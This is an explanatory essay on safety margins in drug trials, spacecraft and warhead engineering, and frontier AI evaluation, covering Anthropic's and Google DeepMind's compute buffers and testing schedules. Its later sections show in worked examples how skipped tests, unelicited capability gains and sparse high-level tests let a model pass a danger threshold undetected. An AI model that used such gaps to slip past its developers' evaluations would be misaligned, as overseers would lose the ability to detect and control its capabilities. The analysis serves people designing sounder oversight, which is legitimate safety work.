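The three lower doses differ by a factor of five, and choosing between them depends partly on judgement. The occupancy formula suggests that even 0.005 mg/kg could have filled up to a third of the receptors. Sims also points out that nobody knew how the mouse antibody's strength compared with TGN1412's, and that there is no simple procedure for calculating a MABEL.

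The method depends on a laboratory test that shows the relevant effect. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reported that investigators eventually reproduced the reaction with human cells. The antibody set off a strong release of cytokines from human blood cells if the researchers first fixed it to a surface, but not if they added it in solution. A company that had estimated the MABEL from cytokine release, using only the dissolved antibody, would have found no effect and might have chosen another dangerous dose. The method replaces the assumption that macaques react as people do with the assumption that cells in a dish do.

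A low first dose also protects only the first people to receive it. The trial is designed to increase the dose, which will at some point reach the range where the drug acts. Sims therefore suggests using early human results to choose each later dose, and possibly splitting a dose over three days, with 10% given on the first day.

### The European rules and the Rennes trial

In 2007 the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline for first trials of what it called high-risk medicinal products. It introduced the MABEL and advised companies to give the drug to one volunteer first, often called a sentinel, while the others wait. According to Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German advocacy group, the reasoning was that using a sentinel would probably have spared five of the six men in London.

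In January 2016 a volunteer died in a trial that Biotrial was running in Rennes, France. The drug was a small molecule, the type of drug for which ordinary margins have the longest record. The harm appeared after several days of repeated doses, at a level the trial had reached in steps. Neither a lower first dose nor a wait after the first infusion would have addressed this harm. The agency revised its guideline in July 2017. According to slides by Scholes (2020), the new version has a wider scope, covering small molecules as well as biological drugs, and early trials in general as well as the first dose in a person.

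The older calculation remained in use after the revision. *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of the oligomer modulator anle138b* (2022) reports that researchers testing a possible Parkinson's drug followed the 2017 guideline and still took the dose that was harmless in rats, converted it to a human equivalent and divided by 10.

### How much caution do most drugs need?

The ordinary margin has a reasonable record for the many drugs that give no reason to expect a difference in mechanism as large as TGN1412's. *Establishing risk of human experimentation with drugs*, a 2006 Lancet article, says that most drugs were once small molecules with well-understood actions, and that surveys supported the judgement that the traditional approach was safe for them. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* quotes Gordon Duff, who chaired the official inquiry, as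 saying that clinical trials in general had "an excellent safety record". Scholes calls incidents in first-in-human trials "(very) rare" and lists two examples, London and Rennes.

Putting a number on "rare" is harder. The Royal Statistical Society's working party used freedom of information requests to seek data on the risks of such trials, and recommended that the MHRA publish their designs and serious adverse reactions every year, separately for biological drugs and chemical compounds. Separate figures matter because thousands of uneventful trials of familiar compounds would make the average risk very low without showing how risky it is to try the first drug of a new kind.

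The size of a margin is also a poor guide to which trials are risky. The Parkinson's drug and a treatment for Lassa fever, described in *Safety and Pharmacokinetics of LHF-535, a Potential Treatment for Lassa Fever* (2022), both had a harmless dose of 50 mg/kg a day in rats, the same number as TGN1412's weekly dose in macaques. After converting these doses to human equivalents, the researchers used margins of 10 and a little over 25, while TeGenero's margin was 160.

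A more cautious trial takes longer. The Lassa trial raised its dose by a factor of about 3.2 at each step. A trial that did the same from 0.001 mg/kg would need four extra steps to reach 0.1 mg/kg, and at each one the staff would have to dose a group, watch them and wait for laboratory results. If the participants are patients, some also receive a dose too low to help. After the London trial, fear of a repeat also delayed some treatments and made it harder for companies to raise money for new antibodies.

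The two methods can give similar doses. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* (2022) reports a first dose calculated both ways for ERY974, a cancer antibody that directs T cells against tumours. The MABEL gave 4.9 nanograms per kilogram, and the animal toxicity results, with a tenfold safety factor, gave 3.2. The researchers chose 3, about 33,000 times less than the first dose of TGN1412. An ordinary tenfold factor gave such a low dose because the harmless dose in animals was already tiny, which suggests that this time the animals were reacting to the drug.

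## Spacecraft parts and nuclear warheads approved without a full test

NASA lets some metal parts fly without ever having a strength test, provided engineers can reliably calculate how they will behave. US weapons laboratories face a harder version of this problem with nuclear warheads, which they assess every year even though the United States has not exploded a nuclear device since September 1992. Both groups rely on calculation, so their safety margins have to cover any errors in it.

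### NASA's factors with and without a test

Structural engineers start from the limit load, the largest load they expect a part to experience during its life, including transport, testing and launch. They multiply it by a factor of safety and design the part to withstand the result. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), the current edition of the agency's standard, sets minimum factors for two kinds of failure. A part yields when a load deforms it so much that it no longer works as intended. It reaches its ultimate strength when any further load would break it or make it collapse.

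For metal, the factors depend on how the engineers test. They may build a separate copy of the structure and load it to 1.4 times the limit load, in which case the ultimate factor is 1.4 and the yield factor is 1.0. Or they may test the flight structure itself to only 1.2 times the limit load. The ultimate factor stays at 1.4, but the yield factor rises to 1.25 so that the test does not damage the hardware. This avoids building a copy, but it does not show directly how much load would break the structure.

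NASA specifies no safety factor for untested metal parts. Projects that skip the test generally have to use larger factors than they would for tested parts, but NASA warns that a larger factor does not by itself justify skipping the test. The project must submit an analysis with an engineering rationale and write its own criteria for omitting the test, which NASA's technical authority must approve.

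The agency gives three examples of acceptable criteria. The structure may be simple, with obvious load paths and loads that engineers can predict with confidence. It may closely resemble an earlier structure that passed its test, as long as the earlier results agreed well with the calculations and the manufacturer has kept the same control over production. Or the project may test only the critical pieces that are hard to analyse, and show that the calculations match the results.

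Resemblance to a tested structure can therefore justify skipping a test only if there is evidence that the calculations worked for that structure. By the same rule, an AI developer who wanted to skip a test because a new model resembles its reference model would first have to show that its method had predicted the reference model's results.

*Structural Design Requirements and Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (Bernstein, 2011) gives a reason for the warning about larger factors, which is that they may not make up for errors in the analysis or underestimated loads. This applies even though the untested parts in question are mostly minor ones, such as brackets, equipment housings and cable supports. The document sets out the consensus of a group of engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, but does not have the agency's final approval.

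In two special cases, NASA does allow the test to be skipped if the design meets a higher safety factor. Unpressurised glass on a robotic mission needs an ultimate factor of 3.0 with a test and 5.0 on analysis alone. For a crew module that has to withstand higher pressure outside than inside, the factors are 1.5 with a test and 2.0 without. Pairs of factors for metal appear elsewhere, for example in Sandia National Laboratories' *Mechanical Specification*, which covers some of the laboratory's own hardware.

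| Structure and type of failure | Factor with a test | Factor without |
|---|---|---|
| Metal, ultimate (NASA) | 1.4 | none given |
| Unpressurised glass, ultimate (NASA) | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Crew module under outside pressure, ultimate (NASA) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Metal, ultimate (Sandia) | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Metal, yield (Sandia) | 1.32 | 1.60 |
| Composite, ultimate (Sandia) | 1.5 | 2.00 |
| Bonded joint, ultimate (Sandia) | 1.73 | 2.30 |

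In these examples, engineers raise the safety factor by between a fifth and two-thirds when a test is missing, whereas toxicologists often multiply by 3 or 10 for a missing study. Engineers can add so little because they know the material and the loads well. NASA allows projects to use its factors only if they have defined the loads and the operating environment well, and its standard assumes materials whose properties engineers have already measured thoroughly.

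### A bracket under load

Suppose that an invented metal bracket has a limit load of 10,000 newtons, about the weight of a small car. Engineers calculate that it will yield at 15,000 newtons and break at 18,000. NASA defines the margin of safety as

margin of safety = allowable load ÷ (limit load × factor of safety) − 1.

Sandia requires a margin above zero. With its factors for tested metal, the bracket passes on both counts:

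- ultimate: 18,000 ÷ (10,000 × 1.50) − 1 = +0.20
- yield: 15,000 ÷ (10,000 × 1.32) − 1 = +0.14

With the factors for untested metal, it fails on both:

- ultimate: 18,000 ÷ (10,000 × 2.00) − 1 = −0.10
- yield: 15,000 ÷ (10,000 × 1.60) − 1 = −0.06

The engineers can either test the bracket or redesign it to yield above 16,000 newtons and break above 20,000. The redesigned bracket, which is heavier, will survive the limit load as long as its true breaking strength is at least half the calculated value. With a safety factor of 1.5 instead of 2, its true strength would have to be at least two-thirds of that value.

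The margin may also have to cover an error in the load. If the bracket is 30% weaker than calculated and the real load is 30% higher than predicted, the bracket needs a factor of 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.86, to survive. The untested bracket, with a factor of 2, would hold. A test would have exposed the weakness but not the extra load, because engineers set the test load from the same predicted limit load. Bernstein's concern about underestimated loads therefore also applies to tested parts, which have the smaller factor.

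European engineers use separate factors for some of these uncertainties. Under the European Cooperation for Space Standardization's standard (ECSS, 2019), they multiply loads by a "model factor" to allow for errors in their mathematical models. This factor is typically 1.2 at the start of a new satellite project, and engineers can reduce it in steps to 1.0 as test measurements come to agree with the model. Launch vehicles need another factor to cover, among other things, untested zones and incomplete knowledge of how the structure might fail. ECSS gives no typical value for this factor, but designers must justify the value they choose. For satellites, engineers apply the factor for qualification testing only once, to the whole system, because applying it again to each part would count the same margin repeatedly.

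Johnson's engineers have a similar factor for joints. Designers multiply the load by 1.15 if they have not proved a joint's strength in a test that reproduces the actual stresses, because the load may take a different path through the real joint than in the idealised model. They can drop the factor after comprehensive testing.

### Structures that NASA insists on testing

NASA requires tests for some structures, however large the safety factor. Straps, fabrics and inflatable structures need an ultimate factor of 4.0 if their failure could cause the loss of a life or the vehicle, and projects must test them as well. Every crew module, propellant tank and solid rocket motor case has to pass a pressure test. Projects must also test pressurised glass, since glass always contains flaws and moisture makes its cracks grow. According to NASA, published strengths for glass almost never apply to its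 missions.

Engineers can also go wrong by using a correction from one kind of structure on another. Real thin-walled cylinders buckle under less compression than engineers calculate, because the calculations usually assume an ideal shape. Engineers therefore multiply the result by a "knockdown factor" based on experiments. If the calculation gives 100 tonnes and the factor is 0.65, they count on 65 tonnes. NASA cautions that the 0.65 commonly used for composite shells may not be low enough for certain designs outside the scope of the publication it comes from. An engineer who applied it to such a design could overestimate the strength even though the factor is based on real data.

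A project that cannot meet a required factor can ask for an exception by submitting a written risk assessment. If the technical authority agrees, it grants a waiver for that case only, and later missions may not cite it as a precedent. This stops a series of small exceptions from becoming the new standard. That could easily happen to an AI developer that compares each new model with the last one it excused from testing.

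### A strut that broke at a fifth of its rating

On 28 June 2015, a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket was carrying cargo to the International Space Station on the CRS-7 mission when its second stage failed 139 seconds into the flight. Inside that stage's liquid oxygen tank, struts held a bottle of pressurised helium in place. NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) found it credible that a rod end, the steel eye bolt at the end of a strut, snapped under the loads of the ascent. The bottle was buoyant in the liquid oxygen, so it shot upwards and burst the top of the tank. The rocket went from normal flight to destruction in less than a second.

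About three weeks later, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the strut had failed at 2,000 pounds of force, although its material was certified to handle 10,000, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA releases summary of investigation into SpaceX’s 2015 launch failure* (2018). In a statement carried by SpaceNews, SpaceX said it had used these struts on every earlier Falcon 9 flight and that they were certified for well beyond the expected loads. In its *CRS-7 Investigation Update*, the company called these conclusions preliminary and promised extra audits to check that parts performed as certified. Its investigators later named a material defect as the most probable cause of the break.

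NASA's review team agreed about the sequence of events but not about what started it. The team thought a material defect was possible, but no more likely than damage during manufacture, incorrect installation, damage from something else in the tank, or a break elsewhere in the strut. It also identified a design error. SpaceX had used an industrial-grade casting instead of an aerospace-grade part to carry a critical load at extremely low temperatures. The company had not adequately screened the part or adequately tested it under the loads predicted for flight, and had disregarded the manufacturer's recommendation to use a factor of safety of 4 with this grade of part.

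Both explanations could be true, since screening is supposed to catch defective castings before they fly. If a supplier delivered one bad batch, the buyer needs better inspection. But if the part was unsuitable for the job, even a flawless one might be unsafe, and the buyer needs a different part or a realistic test. NASA's account better explains why the rating was a poor basis for a margin, because nobody had adequately shown that the rating would hold for this part in those conditions.

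A larger safety factor might not have been enough. If Musk's figure and the manufacturer's advice refer to the same part, a factor of 4 on a rating of 10,000 pounds would have allowed loads of up to 2,500 pounds, more than the 2,000 at which the strut apparently broke. SpaceX could have chosen a factor above 5, but it had no test result showing that it needed one.

The record of successful flights was also weaker evidence than it may have seemed. This version of the rocket had flown successfully 13 times, but a rocket with a one-in-five chance of failing on each flight would still have about a 5.5% chance of 13 successes in a row (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). A successful flight also doesn't show how close any strut came to breaking.

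NASA's investigators could not fully explain 9 of the 115 telemetry readings from the moment of failure, and they never settled on a single cause for the break. They also found a similar mistake, unrelated to the accident, elsewhere in the rocket. SpaceX had used commercial wire ropes to support a pipe without following the manufacturer's caution to order pre-stretched ropes where length is critical. SpaceX and NASA dealt with all the credible causes before the same version of the rocket flew again, successfully, in January 2016.

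### Dividing the margin by the uncertainty

Warhead designers can't load a copy of a warhead to 1.4 times its limit, and the only complete test is a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design the nuclear parts, combine several kinds of partial evidence. They take warheads apart and inspect them. They use explosives to compress plutonium in experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. They run computer simulations and check them against records of more than 1,000 US test explosions. Sandia, which engineers most of the other parts, can test many of them directly. Every year the directors of the three laboratories report whether the warheads remain safe and reliable and whether any problem requires a nuclear test.

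In the early 2000s the laboratories adopted "quantification of margins and uncertainties" as a common way to express their confidence. A warhead works in stages, and each stage has to deliver enough energy to set off the next. For each critical stage, designers estimate the margin *M*, the difference between the expected performance and the lowest performance that would still work. They divide it by *U*, the uncertainty in that difference. The ratio *M*/*U* should be greater than 1, preferably well above.

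Suppose the first stage should deliver 100 and the second needs at least 80, in invented units, so *M* is 20. The designers think their estimate of the output could be wrong by 8 and their estimate of the requirement by 6. If the two errors are independent, they can take *U* as the square root of 8² + 6², which is 10, and *M*/*U* is 2. If they fear both errors will go the wrong way together, they add them, so *U* is 14 and *M*/*U* is about 1.4.

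If ageing reduces the output by 8, *M* falls to 12, and the ratio becomes 1.2 by the first method and about 0.86 by the second. Whether the warhead passes therefore depends on how the designers combine their uncertainties. Toxicologists had the same difficulty with phenol.

The meaning of the ratio also depends on how the designers define *U*. If *U* is an absolute bound on the error, any ratio above 1 means the stage will work. If the errors follow a bell curve and *U* is one standard deviation, a ratio of 1 leaves a 16% chance of failure. If *U* is two standard deviations, the chance is 2.3%. A table of ratios is of little use to an outsider who does not know which definition the laboratory used.

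The National Research Council reviewed the method in 2008 and judged it sound and valuable, but found that the laboratories were applying it in different ways and still had work to do on identifying and combining the uncertainties. Designers who use the method must state which failures they considered and how much margin they left for each, so that a rival laboratory can challenge the figures, many of which still come from expert judgement.

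### Failures that nobody included

The main objection is that the designers leave some uncertainties out of *U*. They adjusted their simulations to reproduce old explosions, so agreement with those explosions is weak evidence about a warhead that has aged or been rebuilt with different materials. They also can assign an uncertainty only to a failure they have thought of. In the invented example, an unsuspected process that took 25 units from the first stage would make the warhead fail, even though its calculated ratio was 2. TeGenero's factor of 160 had the same weakness.

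The testing record partly supports both sides. In 1987 scientists at Livermore reported to Congress that about a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to find or resolve problems. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, reviewed the record that year and concluded that the United States could rely on remanufactured warheads of existing designs without further nuclear tests. His argument is strongest for close copies of a tested design and weakens with each change to that design.

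Plutonium ageing is the best-studied example of a change that past nuclear tests could not have revealed. As plutonium decays, it knocks atoms out of place and leaves helium behind, which might eventually alter how the metal behaves when explosives compress it. Because the laboratories could not wait several decades for an answer, they mixed in a faster-decaying form of plutonium so that samples would accumulate many decades of damage in a few years. Using this proxy test means assuming that damage done quickly has the same effects as damage done slowly.

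In 2006 the laboratories estimated that the plutonium cores of most US warheads would last at least 85 years, up from earlier estimates of 45 to 60. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, reviewed the work and concluded that, considering only plutonium ageing, most types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years and the others had problems with clear solutions. But in 2019 JASON said the government had not given ageing research enough priority since 2006. It called for a focused research programme and urged the country to resume making cores as soon as possible in case ageing proved to be a problem. New cores would reduce the dependence on the lifetime estimate.

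### The argument over a return to testing

Some American officials want warheads to be tested in full. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons in the real world and not rely only on computer models. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department is responsible for such tests, said the planned ones were system tests without a nuclear explosion. The argument continued in February 2026, when the State Department accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear explosive test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that monitors for such tests said its network had detected nothing consistent with one.

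Much of this debate is about deterring rivals. Opponents of testing point out that China has carried out only about 45 announced or detected explosions, so the United States would give up a large advantage in data if every country resumed testing.

The technical case for a few test explosions depends on what the laboratories want to learn. One test could expose a serious error in the simulations, particularly if the designers gave reviewers their prediction beforehand. It would provide little evidence of reliability, since a design that failed half the time would pass a single test half the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of warheads would fail, the laboratories would need 59 successful explosions in a row.

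## Skipping tests between model versions: buffers in compute and time

Unlike warhead designers, who assess the same design for decades, AI developers assess a product that keeps changing while they test it. During training, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and each tends to be a little more capable than the last. Running every dangerous-capability evaluation on every checkpoint would take too long, so the developer tests only some checkpoints and decides how far the model may advance before it needs testing again.

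Anthropic (2023) explained the problem in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers train models in a limited number of sizes, so the step from one model to the next can be large. Stopping to test a half-trained model takes effort, and serious tests are slow because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first (train it further on examples of the task). The result can also mislead, since a half-trained model may score low only because it has not yet had the later training that makes it useful.

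### A factor of six

Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. To allow for the gap between tests, it aimed to design the tests to trigger early, when a model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the level that worried the company.

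Suppose a capability becomes dangerous in models with 60 units of effective compute. The tests should trigger at 10. A model just below 10 does not trigger them, but its successor, tested just below 40, does. The developer can then increase effective compute by a factor of 1.5 before reaching 60. Anthropic wanted this extra room so that training could continue safely during testing.

The policy uses multiples because going from 10 units of effective compute to 40 tends to improve a model roughly as much as going from 40 to 160. Effective compute is an estimate, which Anthropic proposed to track through measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text. If a better training method lets a model trained with 2 units of compute predict text as well as earlier models trained with 8, its effective compute is 8. This works for general ability but can miss a gain in a narrow, dangerous skill,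 and the fourfold trigger might then come too late.

Google DeepMind also used a factor of six in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to choose early-warning tests so that it was confident a model would trigger them before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level. It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

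Because Google DeepMind's buffer was the same size as its testing interval, it left no room for delay. In the example, a model just below 10 would next be tested just below 60. If the test took a few weeks and training continued, the model could cross the line before the testers had results. DeepMind also treated compute and fine-tuning as alternatives in the buffer, although a model can gain from both between two tests. *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* points out that the testing schedule was only an aim, not a commitment.

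Neither company published data showing that six was the right number. Anthropic's stated reason for choosing it was that it was larger than four. Toxicologists can check the factor they use for a missing study against results from fully tested chemicals, but in 2023 AI developers had no comparable record of models that had crossed a dangerous threshold.

Anthropic said what it would do if the buffer failed. If a model had already crossed the next level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. If a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and review its existing uses. It expected the buffer to make withdrawing a model unnecessary in most cases.

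### What people can add after training

Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on how much better a model can become without retraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), published three months after Anthropic's policy, reviews methods such as teaching a model to use a web browser, prompting it to reason in steps, and having it produce many answers and choosing the best.

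To compare such different methods, they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. For example, suppose a search tool raises a model's score from 40% to 55%. If a model without the tool would need eight times as much training compute to reach 55%, the tool's gain is 8. Most of the methods they reviewed had gains of more than 5, and some had gains of more than 20. When a method required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

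These figures show roughly how large the elicitation gap can be. If testers leave out a method with a gain of 5, they are in effect testing a model with a fifth of the compute. But the gap in a given evaluation depends on which methods the testers missed. Davidson and colleagues also relied on published benchmark results instead of running their own experiments. In addition, a method that helps greatly with arithmetic may do little for laboratory work. Their estimates are therefore good evidence that gains of this size occur, but weaker evidence about the gain to expect on a given dangerous task.

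A gain of 5 is already too much for the sixfold buffer if the developer has also skipped a test. In the invented example, the tests trigger at 10 and the danger begins at 60. A developer tests a model just below 10 and then trains a successor with just under four times the effective compute. It skips the tests because the increase is less than fourfold. The successor is now at about 40, and only a factor of 1.5 remains. A few weeks later, users connect it to new tools that have a compute-equivalent gain of 5. The total increase since the last test is

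4 × 5 = 20,

so the model now performs like one with about 200 units, more than three times the dangerous level. To cover both the skipped test and the later gain, the buffer would have had to be 20. With a buffer of 6 and a later gain of 5, the developer could have increased effective compute by a factor of only 1.2 before testing again.

Anthropic's quarterly tests would probably have found the problem, but perhaps not until weeks after users did. Anthropic could then have added safeguards to a model running on its own computers, but could have done nothing about a copy that someone had already stolen.

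The example counts the whole gain as new, which would be wrong if the testers had already used similar tools. Anthropic's 2023 threshold included anything a model could do with the best methods known to the company, if they cost less than 1% of the cost of training. A thorough test would therefore have included many of the gains that Davidson and colleagues describe, and adding them to the buffer would count them twice. The buffer should include only gains from methods that the testers missed or that someone invented later. If the testers had captured half of the gain in logarithmic terms, a factor of √5, or about 2.2, would remain, and the total would be about 8.9, still above 6.

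Multiplying 4 by 5 also assumes that the tools help the successor as much as they would have helped the earlier model. They might help less if the successor can already do much of the task without them, or more if the earlier model was too unreliable to use them.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the first version in October of that year. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months. It also added a quick initial assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a full set of tests. If a model was less than fourfold ahead in effective compute, and less than six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated, it needed no further testing unless the official responsible for the policy decided otherwise.

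Anthropic said that testing every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. It also planned to measure effective compute on data from areas closer to the risks, such as coding and science, which partly addresses the problem of narrow skills. It used months to measure improvements made after training only because it had no better measure of their effect.

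The same document contains an informal estimate of that effect, a factor of 3 a year. This makes it possible to check the two schedules, if the gains build up steadily:

- over three months they come to 3^0.25, or about 1.3, and 4 × 1.3 is about 5.3
- over six months they come to 3^0.5, or about 1.7, and 4 × 1.7 is about 6.9

A model could therefore have stayed within the old sixfold buffer under the 2023 schedule but exceeded it under the 2024 schedule. At this average rate, a gain of 5 takes about a year and a half, so the worked example is possible only with a sudden improvement. Davidson and colleagues show that a single method can produce one.

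By then, however, Anthropic had removed the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model should have. It instead required an argument that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were surprising advances in widely accessible methods. The argument had to include informal forecasts of how much scores would rise before the next round of tests through further training and better elicitation. It also had to leave some headroom in case someone stole the model and improved it in the following months, although Anthropic called the effect of such improvements very difficult to estimate. If the company could not make the argument, it would treat the model as over the threshold.

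The change was reasonable in some respects. Nobody had shown that a sixfold buffer was enough, and the worked example suggests that it often was not. A written argument can also include facts about a particular model that a fixed number leaves out. But outsiders could have checked a sixfold buffer against later results, which they can't do with an unspecified amount of headroom. Anthropic did keep one adjustable limit. If a model was just below a threshold, the responsible official could restrict the next increase in training to less than fourfold until stronger safeguards were ready.

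### When the hardest tests are missing

A buffer works only if the tests trigger at the level their designers intended. Suppose the early-warning tests in the example trigger at 30 units instead of 10. The real buffer is then a factor of 2. A model just below 30 does not trigger them, and its next test comes just below 120, after it has crossed 60.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a mathematical account of how gaps in testing lead to errors of this kind. It ranks all dangers, and the tests for them, on one scale from mild to severe. A system cannot trigger a test for a danger beyond its true level, and a test at or below that level may detect the danger or miss it. The evaluators' estimate is the most severe danger that any test detects.

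This estimate is a lower bound, because the calculation assumes that tests never give false alarms. How far it falls below the truth depends on the sensitivity of the tests, *r*, which can differ from one part of the scale to another. If the true level is *y*, the probability that the estimate is no higher than *x* is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*.

If the sensitivity is constant at *k* over a distance *d*, the chance that every test in that stretch misses is e^(−*kd*). Doubling either *k* or *d* squares this chance, so a 30% chance falls to 9%.

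Bova and colleagues illustrate the effect on a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. Their results correspond to a sensitivity of 2 for a good set of tests and 0.5 for a weak one. By the time a system reaches level 10, it is five units past the threshold, and the chance that the weak tests have never detected the crossing is e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%.

Now suppose the evaluators have few tests for severe dangers, so the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The weak tests have one unit at 0.5 and four at 0.1, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to e^(−0.9), or about 41%. For the good tests it is only about 9%, because they will probably catch the crossing between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold is at 8, the good tests lose this advantage, since even good tests for milder dangers can't show that a system has passed 8. Both sets then have only two units at a sensitivity of 0.1,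 and the chance of a miss is about 82%.

The estimate of a system's overall danger suffers in the same way. For a system whose true level is 10, the formula gives these average estimates:

| Tests | Same sensitivity throughout | Few tests above level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (sensitivity 2) | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Weak (sensitivity 0.5) | 8.0 | 5.4 |

When few tests measure the highest capability levels, the average estimate stays near 6 even for a system at the maximum level. Someone who plotted the estimates over time could wrongly conclude that progress in dangerous capabilities had slowed, when the systems had only moved beyond the range the tests cover well.

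Missing tests also delay detection. If systems advance one level per period and sensitivity is the same throughout, the good tests detect a crossing at level 5 about half a period late on average, and the weak ones about one and a half periods late. If there are no tests around the threshold, nobody can detect the crossing until a system reaches the next level that has tests.

Moving all the tests to the top of the scale creates a different problem. Bova and colleagues reversed the sensitivities, with few tests below level 6 and many above it. The evaluators would probably still notice the crossing, but about one period later than with good coverage throughout, and with little warning. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

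The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the sensitivity of real tests in these units. Putting every danger on one scale is also a strong simplification, because a system may be far better at hacking than at chemistry. The formula also treats failures to detect a danger as independent. If a single cause, such as a missing tool, makes a system fail all the tests, adding similar tests will help much less than the formula implies. The conclusion that tests for mild dangers reveal little about severe ones does not depend on the specific numbers.

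Bova and colleagues write that competition can create these gaps, because a developer racing to release a product has less time to build tests for severe dangers. They add that a company facing a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and spend its remaining effort justifying that decision. The buffer then fails even though the test triggered on time.

### The rules in late 2026

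Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer contains the fourfold trigger or a numerical buffer. The sixfold figure appears only in the list of past changes.

Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly available models and any models used internally that it judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it concludes that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

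| Policy | Compute trigger | Time trigger | Numerical buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 6 times |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times (an aim) | 3 months (an aim) | 6 times, or 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4 times | 6 months | none |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | none | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | none |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because a Risk Report analyzes all the available evidence and is not a round of tests. Anthropic publishes a separate document, the system card, with new models, and may test far more often than it reports. But the policy lets the company decide what "significantly more capable" means, whereas the 2024 version required it to test again once it measured a fourfold increase.

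In 2024 Anthropic roughly estimated that the effective scale of leading models, including improvements made after training, had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, effective scale grows about 5.9-fold (√35) in six months, which would use up almost all of the old sixfold buffer between one report and the next. The requirement to analyse significantly more capable models separately is meant to cover such cases, but how well it does so depends largely on how strictly the company applies it.

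Google DeepMind has also revised its framework several times. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. The company's approach still starts from early-warning evaluations. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it adds a broader assessment, in which it looks systematically for risks, analyses the model's capabilities and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. The company also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. This is a margin too, but the announcement gives no multiple of compute for it.

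Developers more commonly set a schedule for tests than a buffer. In December 2025 METR found that nine of the twelve published company policies addressed how often to evaluate models. A schedule limits how old a result can get, but the developer still has to judge how far below the threshold a model must be for the result to stay valid until the next test.

Anthropic's current policy still uses effective compute to measure the pace of AI progress. One of its thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for instance by doubling the rate of progress. In the company's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, a ninefold increase in total. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, an increase of about 81-fold. A sixfold buffer would last nearly ten months at the normal rate and less than five at the doubled rate.

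## Treating a model as dangerous when tests cannot settle it

When Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024, it promised to treat a model as over a threshold whenever it could not make a good argument that the model was under it. Seven months later, it could not make that argument for one of its models. OpenAI has since taken the same approach several times, first for biology and then for cyberattacks.

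### Two biology decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with what it called AI Safety Level 3 protections. Its policy required these protections once a model's ability to help people with basic training make weapons passed a set threshold. The company said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed that threshold. Its tests had clearly ruled out the danger for every earlier model, but not for Opus 4.

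In one test, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the average score was 63% with Opus 4 and 25% without it, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was only about a tenth below the 2.8 limit, and the trial was small and measured planning but no laboratory work.

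Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block those about making such weapons. It also tightened its security against theft of the model's weights.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and carry out long tasks. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do so. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, automatically monitoring conversations about biology, and banning users who broke the rules.

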